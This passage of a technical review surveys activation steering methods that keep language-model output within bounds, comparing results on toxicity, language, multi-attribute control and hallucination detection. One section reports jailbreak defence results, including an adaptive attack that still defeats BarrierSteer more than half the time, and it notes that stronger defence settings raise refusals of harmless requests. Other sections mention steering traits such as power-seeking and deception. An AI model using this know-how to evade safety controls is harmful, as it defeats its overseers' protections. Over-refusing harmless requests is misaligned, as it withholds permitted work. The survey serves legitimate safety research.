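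The baselines were a polite instruction to a chat-tuned version of each model, ActAdd, and Linear-AcT, which learns a fixed mapping from undesirable activations to desirable ones. On sentiment, LiSeCo was about level with Linear-AcT and ahead of the others in both effect and fluency. On toxicity it was competitive, and on Spanish it beat all of them. It also left harmless continuations about as fluent as before, while the baselines, which intervene whether or not the text is harmful, tended to make them worse. The comparison with ActAdd is less informative because that baseline was weak. Its vector came from a single pair of words and acted at one layer and one position. The best strength found for it was 1, even though it produced runs of repeated tokens at that strength and above.

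One prompt in the toxicity test introduced the week's "most unbelievable stories". Without control, Gemma continued with a story about a teacher charged with sexual assault. With LiSeCo, it wrote about a man in Russia who stole a cow and tried to sell it as his pet dog. Both are news items in a neutral tone, so whether the uncontrolled version counted as toxic would depend a good deal on the classifier.

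### From the reading to the text

A lemma in the LiSeCo paper gives a sufficient condition for a reading inside the band to mean that the text is not toxic. For every possible activation, the probe's score must equal the score that the text gets after the activation passes through the remaining layers. Cheng and Amo Alonso concede that this rarely holds. The probe is a weighted sum, which can't reproduce dozens of nonlinear layers, and one pass through those layers yields one token, whereas toxicity usually belongs to a whole phrase or passage.

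Even a small mismatch between the probe's direction and the one that actually drives toxicity can leave toxicity above the limit. In the earlier example, the activation is (2, 0.5) and the probe's direction is (3, 4). If toxicity actually depends on the direction (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the probe's, the correction lowers the true value from 9.5 to 6.62. The probe's reading falls to the limit of 5, but the true value is still well above it. Correcting to a lower reading would help here, which may be why the best setting in the experiments was as extreme as 0.005. But a larger correction also moves the activation further from the probe's training data, where its readings are less reliable.

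In the Spanish task, Cheng and Amo Alonso also tried correcting only one layer at a time. When they corrected only the last layer, the probe's score there stayed within bounds at every token, but the average probability of Spanish was between 0.40 and 0.45. Half the openings in this task were already in Spanish, so that is roughly what one would expect with no control. Presumably the next word is mostly determined before the last layer, so the probe's direction there reflects the language without controlling it. Correcting only the middle layer raised the average to 0.78 on Llama, and correcting the last two-thirds of the layers raised it to 0.99.

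The output can also lag behind the correction. Gemma often took several tokens to change language. After an English opening about a flight, it wrote one and a half more sentences in English before switching to Spanish, although the controller had held the readings on the Spanish side since the first new token. This delay is harmless when the goal is Spanish, but a toxicity controller with the same delay would let an insult through. Cheng and Amo Alonso also found the method less effective when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute, and they recommend using it to prevent the attribute from appearing rather than to remove it afterward.

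Finally, the text may differ from the probe's training data. The language probes were trained on news, travel and book sentences, and Cheng and Amo Alonso then tried other kinds of English openings.

| Openings | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament speeches | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
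| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The figures are average probabilities of Spanish. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead, probably because the probe was trained only on English and Spanish, so text only had to be non-English to pass. A toxicity probe could fail in the same way, by missing a kind of abuse that its training comments didn't contain.

The same classifier labelled the probe's training data and graded the toxicity of the outputs, so the evaluation would miss any toxicity that a reader would recognise but the classifier does not.

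### PID steering across layers

LiSeCo corrects each layer as if the others didn't exist, but a controller can also use what happened at earlier layers. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, do this with the most common controller in industry, known as PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$u_k=K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_d\,(e_k-e_{k-1})$$

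Here $u_k$ is the push at layer $k$, and $e_k$ is the remaining gap between the average activations of the unwanted and wanted examples.

They show that ordinary steering with a difference of averages uses only the proportional term, which responds to the current gap. Its weakness is that the push shrinks along with the gap. Suppose each layer widens the gap by 1 and the push removes half the current gap. The gap then settles at 2, where the push of 1 cancels the widening. A stronger push leaves a smaller gap, but a push that removes more than twice the gap makes the gap swing from side to side and grow.

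The integral term adds up the gaps so far, so it keeps pushing after the current gap has closed. If the example starts from a gap of 4 and we add a push of 0.2 times this running total, the gap now goes to zero, because a total of 5 is enough to cancel the widening by itself. But the total first exceeds 5, and the gap overshoots to about −0.5 before it returns to zero. The derivative term responds to changes in the gap and weakens the push while the gap is closing fast, which can limit the overshoot.

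Nguyen and colleagues found that, in both an untrained 150-layer network and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, part of the initial error persisted to the end when they used the proportional term alone. Adding the integral term removed this error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. They also proved that the proportional controller leaves some error whenever the layers keep disturbing the activations.

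The theory covers averages over the example texts, but not the reading for an individual text or the text itself. The controller computes its vectors from those examples beforehand and adds them unchanged while the model writes, so it uses feedback only during preparation. Nguyen and colleagues report that PID steering consistently beat earlier methods, but the comparison below, from a rival group, shows little benefit on toxicity.

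### Planning the corrections with a linear quadratic regulator

An engineer who knows how the later layers will respond can also plan corrections ahead. If the next layer doubles any deviation, a push of 1 before that layer has the same effect as a push of 2 after it. If the layer halves deviations, waiting until after it allows a smaller push. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, plan the corrections with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from 1960.

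The regulator needs a linear model of each layer. Around a typical activation, a small deviation $\delta z_k$ at layer $k$ becomes roughly $A_k\,\delta z_k$ at the next layer, where the matrix $A_k$ comes from differentiating the layer. The controller then minimizes

$$\sum_k\left(\delta z_k^\top Q_k\,\delta z_k+u_k^\top R_k\,u_k\right)\quad\text{with}\quad \delta z_{k+1}\approx A_k\,\delta z_k+u_k .$$

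The matrix $Q_k$ sets the price of being off target and $R_k$ the price of pushing. Working backwards from the last layer gives a matrix $K_k$ for each layer, and the correction is

$$u_k=(\beta_k^*-v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k .$$

The vector $v_k$ is a steering direction of length 1, $v_k^\top z_k$ is the activation's current value along it, and $\beta_k^*$ is the target value. Without $K_k$, this would be LiSeCo's formula for a band of zero width. $K_k$ adjusts the correction to account for how later layers will transform it. LiSeCo also treats the band as a hard constraint, while the regulator balances closeness to the target against the size of the correction and may stop short of the target. Because the target is a single value rather than a range, the regulator also corrects harmless text.

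Computing $A_k$ for every text would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute each matrix once and reuse it. This works only if a layer behaves similarly across texts. In Gemma-2-2B, they found a similarity of about 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between different prompts in the early and late layers, but only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same subject. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where one-layer steering worked best for LiSeCo.

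The toxicity test used 1,000 prompts and was repeated five times. In the table, Mean-AcT is a steering method with only the proportional term, and PID-AcT adds the integral and derivative terms. "Live PID" is Skifstad and colleagues' own version, which reads the activations during generation. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a large rise suggests less natural writing.

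| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Perplexity | Llama-3-8B: toxic | Perplexity | Qwen-2.5-14B: toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16% | 8.95 | 5.14% | 6.74 | 3.26% | 8.30 |
| ActAdd | 1.10% | 11.42 | 0.56% | 12.56 | 0.16% | 10.81 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 8.70 | 0.72% | 7.92 | 3.64% | 10.03 |
| PID-AcT | 0.86% | 8.20 | 0.70% | 7.59 | 3.52% | 8.99 |
| Live PID | 0.80% | 11.68 | 0.66% | 8.10 | 0.60% | 8.17 |
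| Regulator | 0.18% | 12.26 | 0.12% | 8.35 | 0.12% | 9.01 |

The regulator had the lowest toxicity on all three models. On Gemma it also had the highest perplexity, so some of its advantage there may come from stronger steering. ActAdd nearly matched it on Qwen but lost 18 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the regulator lost about one. On the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, live PID's toxicity was 0.28% against the regulator's 0.22%, a difference within the margin of error. Skifstad and colleagues didn't include LiSeCo in the comparison. They used the same toxicity classifier as Cheng and Amo Alonso, so any kind of toxicity it misses would go uncounted in both sets of results.

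The regulator comes with a bound on how far the activations can stray from a reference path, the average activations of the desirable examples:

$$\lVert\delta z_k\rVert\le\lVert\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta z_1\rVert+\sum_{i<k}\lVert\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\left(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert+\tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2\right)$$

The factor $\Phi_{k,i}$ measures how much of a deviation at layer $i$ remains at layer $k$ under control. The term $\varepsilon_i$ accounts for the model not following a path of averages on its own, and $L_i$ measures how sharply layer $i$ departs from its linear model. If the controlled layers shrink deviations quickly enough, early errors decay. A similar bound holds for the reading along $v_k$.

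On Gemma-2-2B, ten test runs stayed within the bound. However, Skifstad and colleagues estimated the constants $L_i$ from sampled runs, so a text with sharper curvature than any in the sample could exceed the bound. The proof also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the reference path, whereas the steering rule responds only to the part along $v_k$. Under those assumptions, the bound applies only to activations within a single pass, not to the words the model generates. In a separate test of 500 stories beginning "Once upon a time", changing the target strength changed how often a chosen concept appeared, but the same strength had different effects for different concepts. A user would have to calibrate the strength for each attribute by reading the generated text.

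### Barriers

LiSeCo waits until the reading has left the band. A control barrier function also limits how fast the activation may approach the edge. Let $b(h)$ be positive when the activation $h$ is safe and negative when it isn't. The controller enforces

$$\dot b\ge-\alpha\,b ,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and one token as the unit of time, an activation at $b=10$ may lose at most 0.1 at the next token, and one at $b=1$ at most 0.01. It can come ever closer to the edge but never cross it. If $b$ is already negative, the condition requires it to recover by at least 1% of the violation per token. At that minimum rate, a violation would take about 70 tokens to halve.

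*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns $b$ from examples with a small neural network, so the boundary between safe and unsafe activations can be curved. Its system, BarrierSteer, measures how the activation at layer 20 has moved since the previous token and makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. For a single barrier, the solution has the same form as LiSeCo's, with the gradient of $b$ in place of the probe's weights. BarrierSteer takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 140 to 191 for an earlier method that searches for the correction step by step. It can also merge several barriers into one.

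They tested it against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into fulfilling a harmful request. Nine known attack methods supplied both training and test prompts, but the harmful requests in the test were new. They also tested it against a tenth method, which was not used in training and adapts its prompts to the defended model.

| Model | Known attacks: undefended | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: undefended | With BarrierSteer |
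|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The percentages are attack success rates. BarrierSteer stopped nearly all known attacks and beat every other defence in the comparison. The adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs, so the protection depended heavily on which barrier each run happened to produce.

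A larger $\alpha$ requires faster recovery. On Qwen, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 29% to 77%, and the MMLU score fell from 56 to 38. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.01, Qwen scored 13.0 on school mathematics, about half the undefended model's 24.9. BarrierSteer may not be the cause, since three of the other steering methods produced almost the same drop, as did an $\alpha$ ten times smaller.

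Under BarrierSteer's theorem, safe activations stay safe and unsafe ones return to safety, provided that the activation moves between tokens as the controller directs. In practice, the model computes each new activation from the token it has just drawn and everything before it. Tran and colleagues rely on the assumption for only one step at a time and check the barrier again at every token. They state that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing what is actually harmful, and that it covers activations but makes no worst-case promise about the text. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the adaptive attack, which can succeed either because the barrier misclassifies the activation or because the correction doesn't change what the model writes.

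### Keeping a distance from the edge

An ordinary barrier allows the activation to sit just inside the limit indefinitely, where the smallest error can carry it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, proposed a filter that preserves a set distance. Let $h$ now stand for the clearance, meaning the toxicity threshold minus the current score, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest clearance allowed. One of their penalty functions, called barrier Lyapunov functions, is

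$$V(h)=\ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon} .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the penalty is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 4.62 at 0.101, and it grows without limit as the clearance approaches 0.1. The controller keeps the penalty at or below the higher of its starting value and its value at a chosen comfortable clearance, so the clearance never reaches the 0.1 margin. If the clearance starts below the comfortable level, the controller brings it back toward that level exponentially.

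The proof applies to an idealised model in which depth is continuous and the controller acts at every instant with unlimited force. It also requires a smooth toxicity score, a starting state that isn't moving toward the margin too fast, and a region where the controller can always influence the score. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% came closer than the margin, which the theorem rules out. This probably happened because the simulation updates the control in steps rather than continuously. The average control effort was 24.2, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary barrier. When an adversary moderately disturbed the control signal, 18% of runs crossed the threshold, compared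 with 55% for the ordinary barrier. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

A margin can absorb errors in the controller's score, which are one reason the score may not match the generated text. If the score never differs from a better classifier's by more than 0.04, keeping it at least 0.1 inside the bound guarantees that the classifier's score is at least 0.06 inside. This guarantee requires a limit on the error at every activation the model might reach, including those produced by the controller's own corrections. Probe accuracies of 80 or 90% don't provide that limit, because they are averages over familiar texts.

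## Steering several attributes in the same activations

A user might want the Adams story to be warm toward both presidents without flattering either. A controller that corrects activations must then keep two measurements, warmth and flattery, within bounds. Correcting one usually changes the other, by an amount that depends on the angle between their directions in activation space.

### Two probes, one activation

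In this example, the activation is (2, 2) and there are two probes of length 1. Probe A is (1, 0) and must read at most 1. Probe B is (0.8, 0.6) and must read at least 3. A reads 2 and B reads 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8, so both readings are outside their limits.

LiSeCo's formula for the smallest correction can be applied to A and B one at a time. Correcting A moves the activation to (1, 2), where B is only 2. Correcting B then adds (0.8, 0.6), which gives (1.8, 2.6). This raises B to 3, but it also raises A to 1.8. Repeating the two corrections shrinks A's excess over 1 to 64% of its previous value each round (the square of 0.8), but A is still 1.33 after the third round.

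A joint correction meets both limits in one step. The first number has to fall to 1, so the second has to rise to (3 − 0.8)/0.6, or 3.67, to meet the limit on B. The correction is therefore (−1, 1.67), with length 1.94. Correcting A alone would take a length of only 1, and correcting B alone would take 0.2. The joint correction is longer because it combines a push of 3.22 against A with a push of 2.78 along B, and these mostly cancel.

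Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of two probes of length 1, and suppose that one reading has to change by $p$ and the other by $q$. The shortest correction $\theta$ that makes exactly those changes satisfies

$$\lVert\theta\rVert^2=\frac{p^2+q^2-2c\,pq}{1-c^2}.$$

In the example, $p=-1$, $q=0.2$ and $c=0.8$. With the same two changes, the cost rises steeply as the probes align.

| Cosine similarity | Length of the joint correction |
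|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.94 |
| 0.95 | 3.82 |
| 0.99 | 8.49 |
| 1 | no solution |

When the similarity is 1, the two probes are identical, so no correction can lower one reading by 1 and raise the other by 0.2. At any smaller similarity a correction exists, though it may be long. With more attributes, every combination of readings is achievable as long as no probe is a weighted sum of the others. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a handful of probes will rarely violate this condition exactly. In practice, control fails sooner, because a long correction takes the activation far from anything the model produces by itself. If the controller may move the activation by at most 2, the example has no solution once the similarity exceeds 0.81.

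Alignment between the two directions calls for a larger push here only because the required changes oppose each other. If A had to rise by 1 instead, that push alone would raise B by 0.8, which is more than required.

### Enforcing several barriers together

BarrierSteer, the system that Tran and colleagues built around learned barriers, can solve this joint problem directly. For two barriers, they give an exact formula for the smallest correction, and its denominator contains the same factor $1-c^2$, with $c$ now the cosine similarity of the barriers' gradients. For a longer list, they merge all the barriers $b_k$ into one:

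$$B(h)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_k e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

$B$ never exceeds the lowest of the $b_k$, so keeping $B$ above zero keeps every barrier above zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets how closely $B$ follows the lowest barrier. With 14 barriers and $\kappa=100$, $B$ is at most 0.026 below that barrier. Correcting for the merged barrier is about 14 times as fast as solving the full problem with all the constraints. However, at such a high $\kappa$ the push almost entirely follows the gradient of whichever barrier is lowest at that token, so conflicting barriers would alternate in determining the push, much as A and B did above.

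Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers separately, one for each category of harmful content in a public dataset, and tested them on new prompts from all 14 categories. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time without control, 4.7% with a single barrier (averaged over the 14), and 0.9% with all 14 merged. When linear probes replaced the neural barriers, the rate with all 14 merged was 2.9%.

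The test shows that separately trained barriers can work together, but these ones were unlikely to conflict. A barrier for a single category removed about four-fifths of the harmful answers across all the categories, so the 14 demands must be largely compatible. Combining a barrier that requires warmth with one that forbids flattery would be a harder test.

### Learning when to push

A controller can also avoid conflicts by applying fewer pushes. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, trained a system called MAT-Steer that has one steering vector $\theta_t$ and one gate $G_t$ for each attribute $t$:

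$$f(a)=a+\sum_t G_t(a)\,\theta_t,\qquad G_t(a)=\sigma(w_t a+b_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, so each gate works like a small probe whose output sets how much of its vector to add to the activation $a$. MAT-Steer then rescales the result to the activation's original length.

Training adjusts the vectors and gates until the edited activations of undesirable examples have the same distribution as the activations of desirable ones. Three penalties limit side effects. The first discourages open gates on activations that are already desirable. The second, a sparsity penalty, pushes most gates to zero on undesirable activations, so that only the relevant vectors act on a token. The third penalizes the squared cosine similarity between every pair of vectors, which pushes the vectors toward being orthogonal without requiring it.

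Steering Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias raised its accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 49.9% to 61.9% for truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% for toxicity, and from 51.8% to 60.3% for bias. The best earlier steering method reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. The gates were also selective, with the toxicity gate averaging 0.61 on toxic sentences and the others 0.14. On neutral sentences, all the gates stayed near 0.1.

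Nguyen and colleagues then removed the penalties one at a time. Accuracy on truthfulness fell from 61.9% to 59.7% without the push toward right angles, to 58.1% without the sparsity penalty, and to 57.4% without the protection of desirable activations. Leaving some activations unchanged thus mattered more than the angles between the vectors, at least for truthfulness. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the same results for toxicity or bias, where interference from the truthfulness vector would show up.

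At inference, MAT-Steer edits activations only at the tokens of the user's request. Its gates depend on the request, but the method doesn't measure the answer as the model generates it, so the control is open-loop with respect to the generated text.

### One rotation for all the attributes

Adding vectors changes an activation's length as well as its direction, and the longest vector tends to dominate the sum. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) rotates the activation instead, which preserves its length. If it rotated separately for each attribute, later rotations would disturb earlier ones, so it combines the directions of all the attributes into one shared subspace and rotates once there.

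At each token, ORBIT measures the activation along each attribute's direction. Attributes with positive readings get no weight, and those with negative readings get weight in proportion to how negative they are. ORBIT adds the weighted directions to get a target direction, then rotates the part of the activation in the shared subspace to point that way. In the simplest case, where two attributes' directions are at right angles and their readings are −3 and −1, the rotation changes the readings to 3 and 1. The rest of the activation stays the same. ORBIT needs only contrasting examples of each attribute and no further training, so a user can change the list of attributes freely, whereas MAT-Steer has to learn new gates when the list changes.

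Ghasemi and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, the geometric gain. It is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes in the attributes, made negative if any attribute failed to improve. Changes of +4 and +1 give +2, while changes of +4 and −1 give −2, even though their ordinary average is +1.5.

The experiments covered five conversational tones, such as expert and concise, and five personality traits, including humour, empathy and deception. Another language model rated each attribute from 0 to 10. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, with plain addition of steering vectors as the comparison. "Weakest" is the change in the target attribute that did worst.

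| Attributes raised together | Geometric gain: addition | Geometric gain: ORBIT | Weakest: addition | Weakest: ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tones | +0.44 | +0.81 | −0.08 | +0.29 |
| 3 tones | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 2 traits | +0.49 | +2.32 | +0.41 | +0.93 |
| 3 traits | +0.11 | +0.99 | −0.14 | +0.24 |

ORBIT's geometric gain was positive in every setting on all three models tested. These scores are averages over many combinations, so they don't confirm Ghasemi and colleagues' claim that all the attributes improve at once. With three tones, the average gain was barely positive and the weakest tone lost a full point, as it did with addition.

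ORBIT also relies partly on addition. After the rotation, it adds an optional push, whose size Ghasemi and colleagues tuned for each combination. For pairs of traits on Qwen-2.5-7B, the average rating was 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the normal push. Doubling the push raised the rating to 4.12 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57 out of 100.

The single shared rotation seems to matter. When Ghasemi and colleagues applied separate rotations for empathy and then sycophancy, the ratings stayed at the unsteered level, about 6.8 for empathy and 1.9 for sycophancy. Reversing the order raised empathy to 7.3 and left sycophancy at 2.0. With its shared rotation, ORBIT reached 8.8 for empathy and 3.4 for sycophancy.

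They also compared ORBIT with MAT-Steer, which had little effect on the personality traits. In a separate test, MAT-Steer made Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers slightly less helpful and less coherent than no steering at all. However, this result comes from a rival group using a different model, and Nguyen and colleagues had reported that MAT-Steer beat every alternative on the same dataset. ORBIT barely changed helpfulness in this test (3.474 against 3.468 out of 4), so its advantage came mostly from greater coherence and shorter answers.

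### Separating the coordinates

The third remedy changes what the controller measures. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) first find the range of strengths over which a vector has a steady effect and clip the control to that range. For a vector that makes a model more power-seeking, the effect levelled off below −0.6 and peaked at 0.5, so a user who chose a strength of 1 would have overshot the peak. They then set each activation's position along the vector to a chosen value, as LiSeCo would with a band of zero width, rather than pushing every activation by the same amount. Finally, they describe the activation in new coordinates, one for each attribute, so that setting one doesn't change the others.

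The new coordinates are the amounts of each steering vector that add up to the activation. Suppose the directions of A and B in the earlier example are also the steering vectors. The activation (2, 2) equals −0.67 times A plus 3.33 times B, so its coordinates are −0.67 and 3.33. Moving one unit along A changes the first coordinate to 0.33 and leaves the second at 3.33. The order of the corrections therefore no longer matters, which Ogasawara and colleagues prove for any set of linearly independent vectors.

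However, the same move still raises probe B's reading by 0.8. The coordinate for B doesn't change because it measures only what A's vector can't contribute. The interference is gone only if the model's behaviour follows this coordinate rather than the probe's original reading, which only an experiment can determine.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. They fixed one trait at a low or high setting and measured the range over which they could still move another. A larger range means they kept more control over the second trait. The figures below are averages over pairs of closely related traits.

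| Test | Other trait | Adding vectors | Setting in turn | Setting in separated coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | low | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | high | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Written answers, rated 0 to 10 | low | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Written answers, rated 0 to 10 | high | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | low | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
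| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | high | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

On Llama's multiple-choice questions, the separated coordinates gave about twice the range of addition, but nearly all of the improvement came from setting values instead of adding to them. In the written answers, which are the most relevant to controlling text, setting without separating hardly changed them, and the full method was only about 0.3 to 0.5 points ahead of addition on a ten-point scale. On Qwen, addition kept the wider range on average when the other trait was high, though not for every pair of traits.

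### Does plain addition work after all?

Papers on steering several attributes usually begin by saying that added vectors interfere with each other, but Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues disputed this in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026). They traced the claim partly to a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues, who had little success summing several vectors into one. A later study by Stolfo and colleagues had successfully combined two instructions by adding each vector at a different layer, though only on one model and a few prompts.

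Kang and colleagues tested each attribute separately at four layers and five strengths, then added the steering vectors together, each at a layer and strength that had worked well alone. Steering worked best at early layers for output language and at middle layers for behavioural attributes. They conclude that simply adding the vectors works reliably under these conditions, but their results vary. For language combined with conciseness, steering generally scored lower than asking for both in the prompt.

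The disagreement narrows once the experiments are side by side.

| | Kang and colleagues | Ghasemi and colleagues | Ogasawara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 (8B, 70B), Qwen2.5 (14B, 32B) | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B, Qwen3-8B |
| Attributes | Language, conciseness and other behaviour | Tones and personality traits | Traits such as seeking power or wealth |
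| Cosine similarity of the vectors | Close to 0 | From about −0.45 to 0.46 between tones | From 0.03 to 0.87 |
| Where and how hard addition pushes | Own layer and strength for each vector | One layer, with one strength tuned per combination | One layer, with a clipped range for each vector |
| Measure | Combined success score, compared with prompting | Improvement of every attribute over no steering | Range of one trait while another is fixed |

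Kang and colleagues combined vectors that were almost at right angles, where the formula for two probes predicts very little extra penalty. The other two groups chose attributes whose vectors overlap or oppose each other. All three results fit the idea that addition works better the more separate the vectors are, and Kang and colleagues suggest that right angles may be a prerequisite. None of the three groups took a strongly aligned pair, such as power-seeking and coordination with a similarity of 0.87, and gave each vector its own layer as well as its own strength. That experiment would show whether careful placement can compensate for strong alignment.

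There is good evidence that steering strength matters. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered truthfulness, toxicity and bias together at the usual strength of 1, the score on the toxicity test fell from 89% to 47%. Clipping the strengths brought it back to 81%, so excessive strength caused most of the drop. The clipped version still did worse than no steering, including on truthfulness, where it scored 54% compared with 63% without steering. Vectors that are nearly at right angles can also interfere with each other. The vectors for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking have a similarity of only 0.03, yet when both were added to the activations, changing the strength of one still shifted the other trait's score, though much less than for closely related traits.

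The measures would also miss different failures. Kang and colleagues average each attribute over all the answers before combining the averages. If half the answers were in German but long and the other half short but in English, both attributes would get partial credit even though no answer met both requests. Their published examples show another weakness. For a prompt asking how vaccination protects people and what herd immunity is, the steered answer listed as a success is short and in German, but it has grammatical mistakes and never mentions herd immunity.

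### Attributes that go together in language

Two attributes can move together because their vectors overlap or because texts with one attribute usually have the other. Better vector geometry can fix only the overlap. Ogasawara and colleagues studied warmth and sycophancy, using the example of a therapy chatbot, which should be kind to patients without agreeing with everything they say. The table shows how often the model chose the sycophantic or the warm answer.

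| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, set in separated coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Reducing sycophancy lowered warmth by 35 points. Adding the warmth vector recovered only 3.5 of them, and separating the coordinates recovered another 13. Warmth was still 18.5 points below that of the unsteered model, so overlap between the vectors explains only part of the loss.

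The link between warmth and sycophancy may come partly from the examples used to make the vectors. Ogasawara and colleagues had language models write the warmth examples in sets of five, from very cold to very warm. The facts and the degree of agreement were supposed to stay the same within each set, so that warmth would change only the manner of the answer. But some examples seem to carry both attributes, and after the team separated the coordinates, the region for activations that are warm but not sycophantic was almost empty. The link also appears without steering vectors. Ogasawara and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

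A text can still be both warm and honest. In one example from Ogasawara and colleagues, a patient who feels low wants to eat ice cream. The model, steered toward warmth and away from sycophancy, expresses sympathy but suggests something healthier. Such answers are less common, so the controller has to counteract the model's usual behavior.

Other pairs of tones come closer to contradicting each other. Ghasemi and colleagues define an expert tone by technical vocabulary, references to research and nuanced analysis, and a concise tone by minimal words and no elaboration. The two vectors have a similarity of −0.45. No choice of coordinates can make an answer both elaborate and minimal, and ORBIT raised conciseness only from 5.8 to 6.4 and expertise from 7.5 to 7.7. Control was far easier when the requested change matched the way the tones normally vary. When steering answers to be more casual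 and less expert, ORBIT raised the casual rating from 1.5 to 8.2 and cut the expert rating from 7.3 to 1.4.

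## Keeping statements factually correct during generation

A reader can judge whether an answer is warm or concise from the text alone, but a sensor for truth needs knowledge from outside the text, such as the base model's memory, a second model or a document. If the Adams story says the two presidents started writing to each other again in 1815, for example, nothing in the sentence shows that the year should be 1812. Which of these sources should take priority depends on the request. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the question is who holds the office today.

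Timing is also a problem. A ban on "Rush" can act at the exact token that would break it, but "began writing again in 18" is not yet true or false. Other claims take a whole sentence. "Franklin brought them back together in 1812" contains a real person and the right year, and only the relation between them is wrong. (A story may also invent some things legitimately, which is a matter for plot control.)

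### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or unsupported. It scores every token as the base model writes it. They trained it on invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

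The labels came from another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each entity in a large set of long answers and labeled any entity it couldn't support as invented. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. They therefore used noisy labels both to train the probes and to evaluate them.

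The simplest version is a linear probe like LiSeCo's, attached to a single layer, which gives each token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to an invented entity. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

where BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ for an invented item and $-\ln(1-p)$ for anything else. The first sum grades every token, with a weight $w_i$ of 10 inside an entity and 1 outside. The second grades only the highest score within each entity $s$. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the emphasis moves from the first sum to the second.

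Obeso and colleagues explain the change with the phrase "born in 2002", where only the final "02" may be wrong. Suppose its four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The loss averaged over the tokens is 1.48, mostly because the probe gave low scores to "born" and "in", which contain no error. The loss on the highest score alone is only 0.11, so one high-scoring token is enough. For a correct entity, the second sum instead requires every token to score low.

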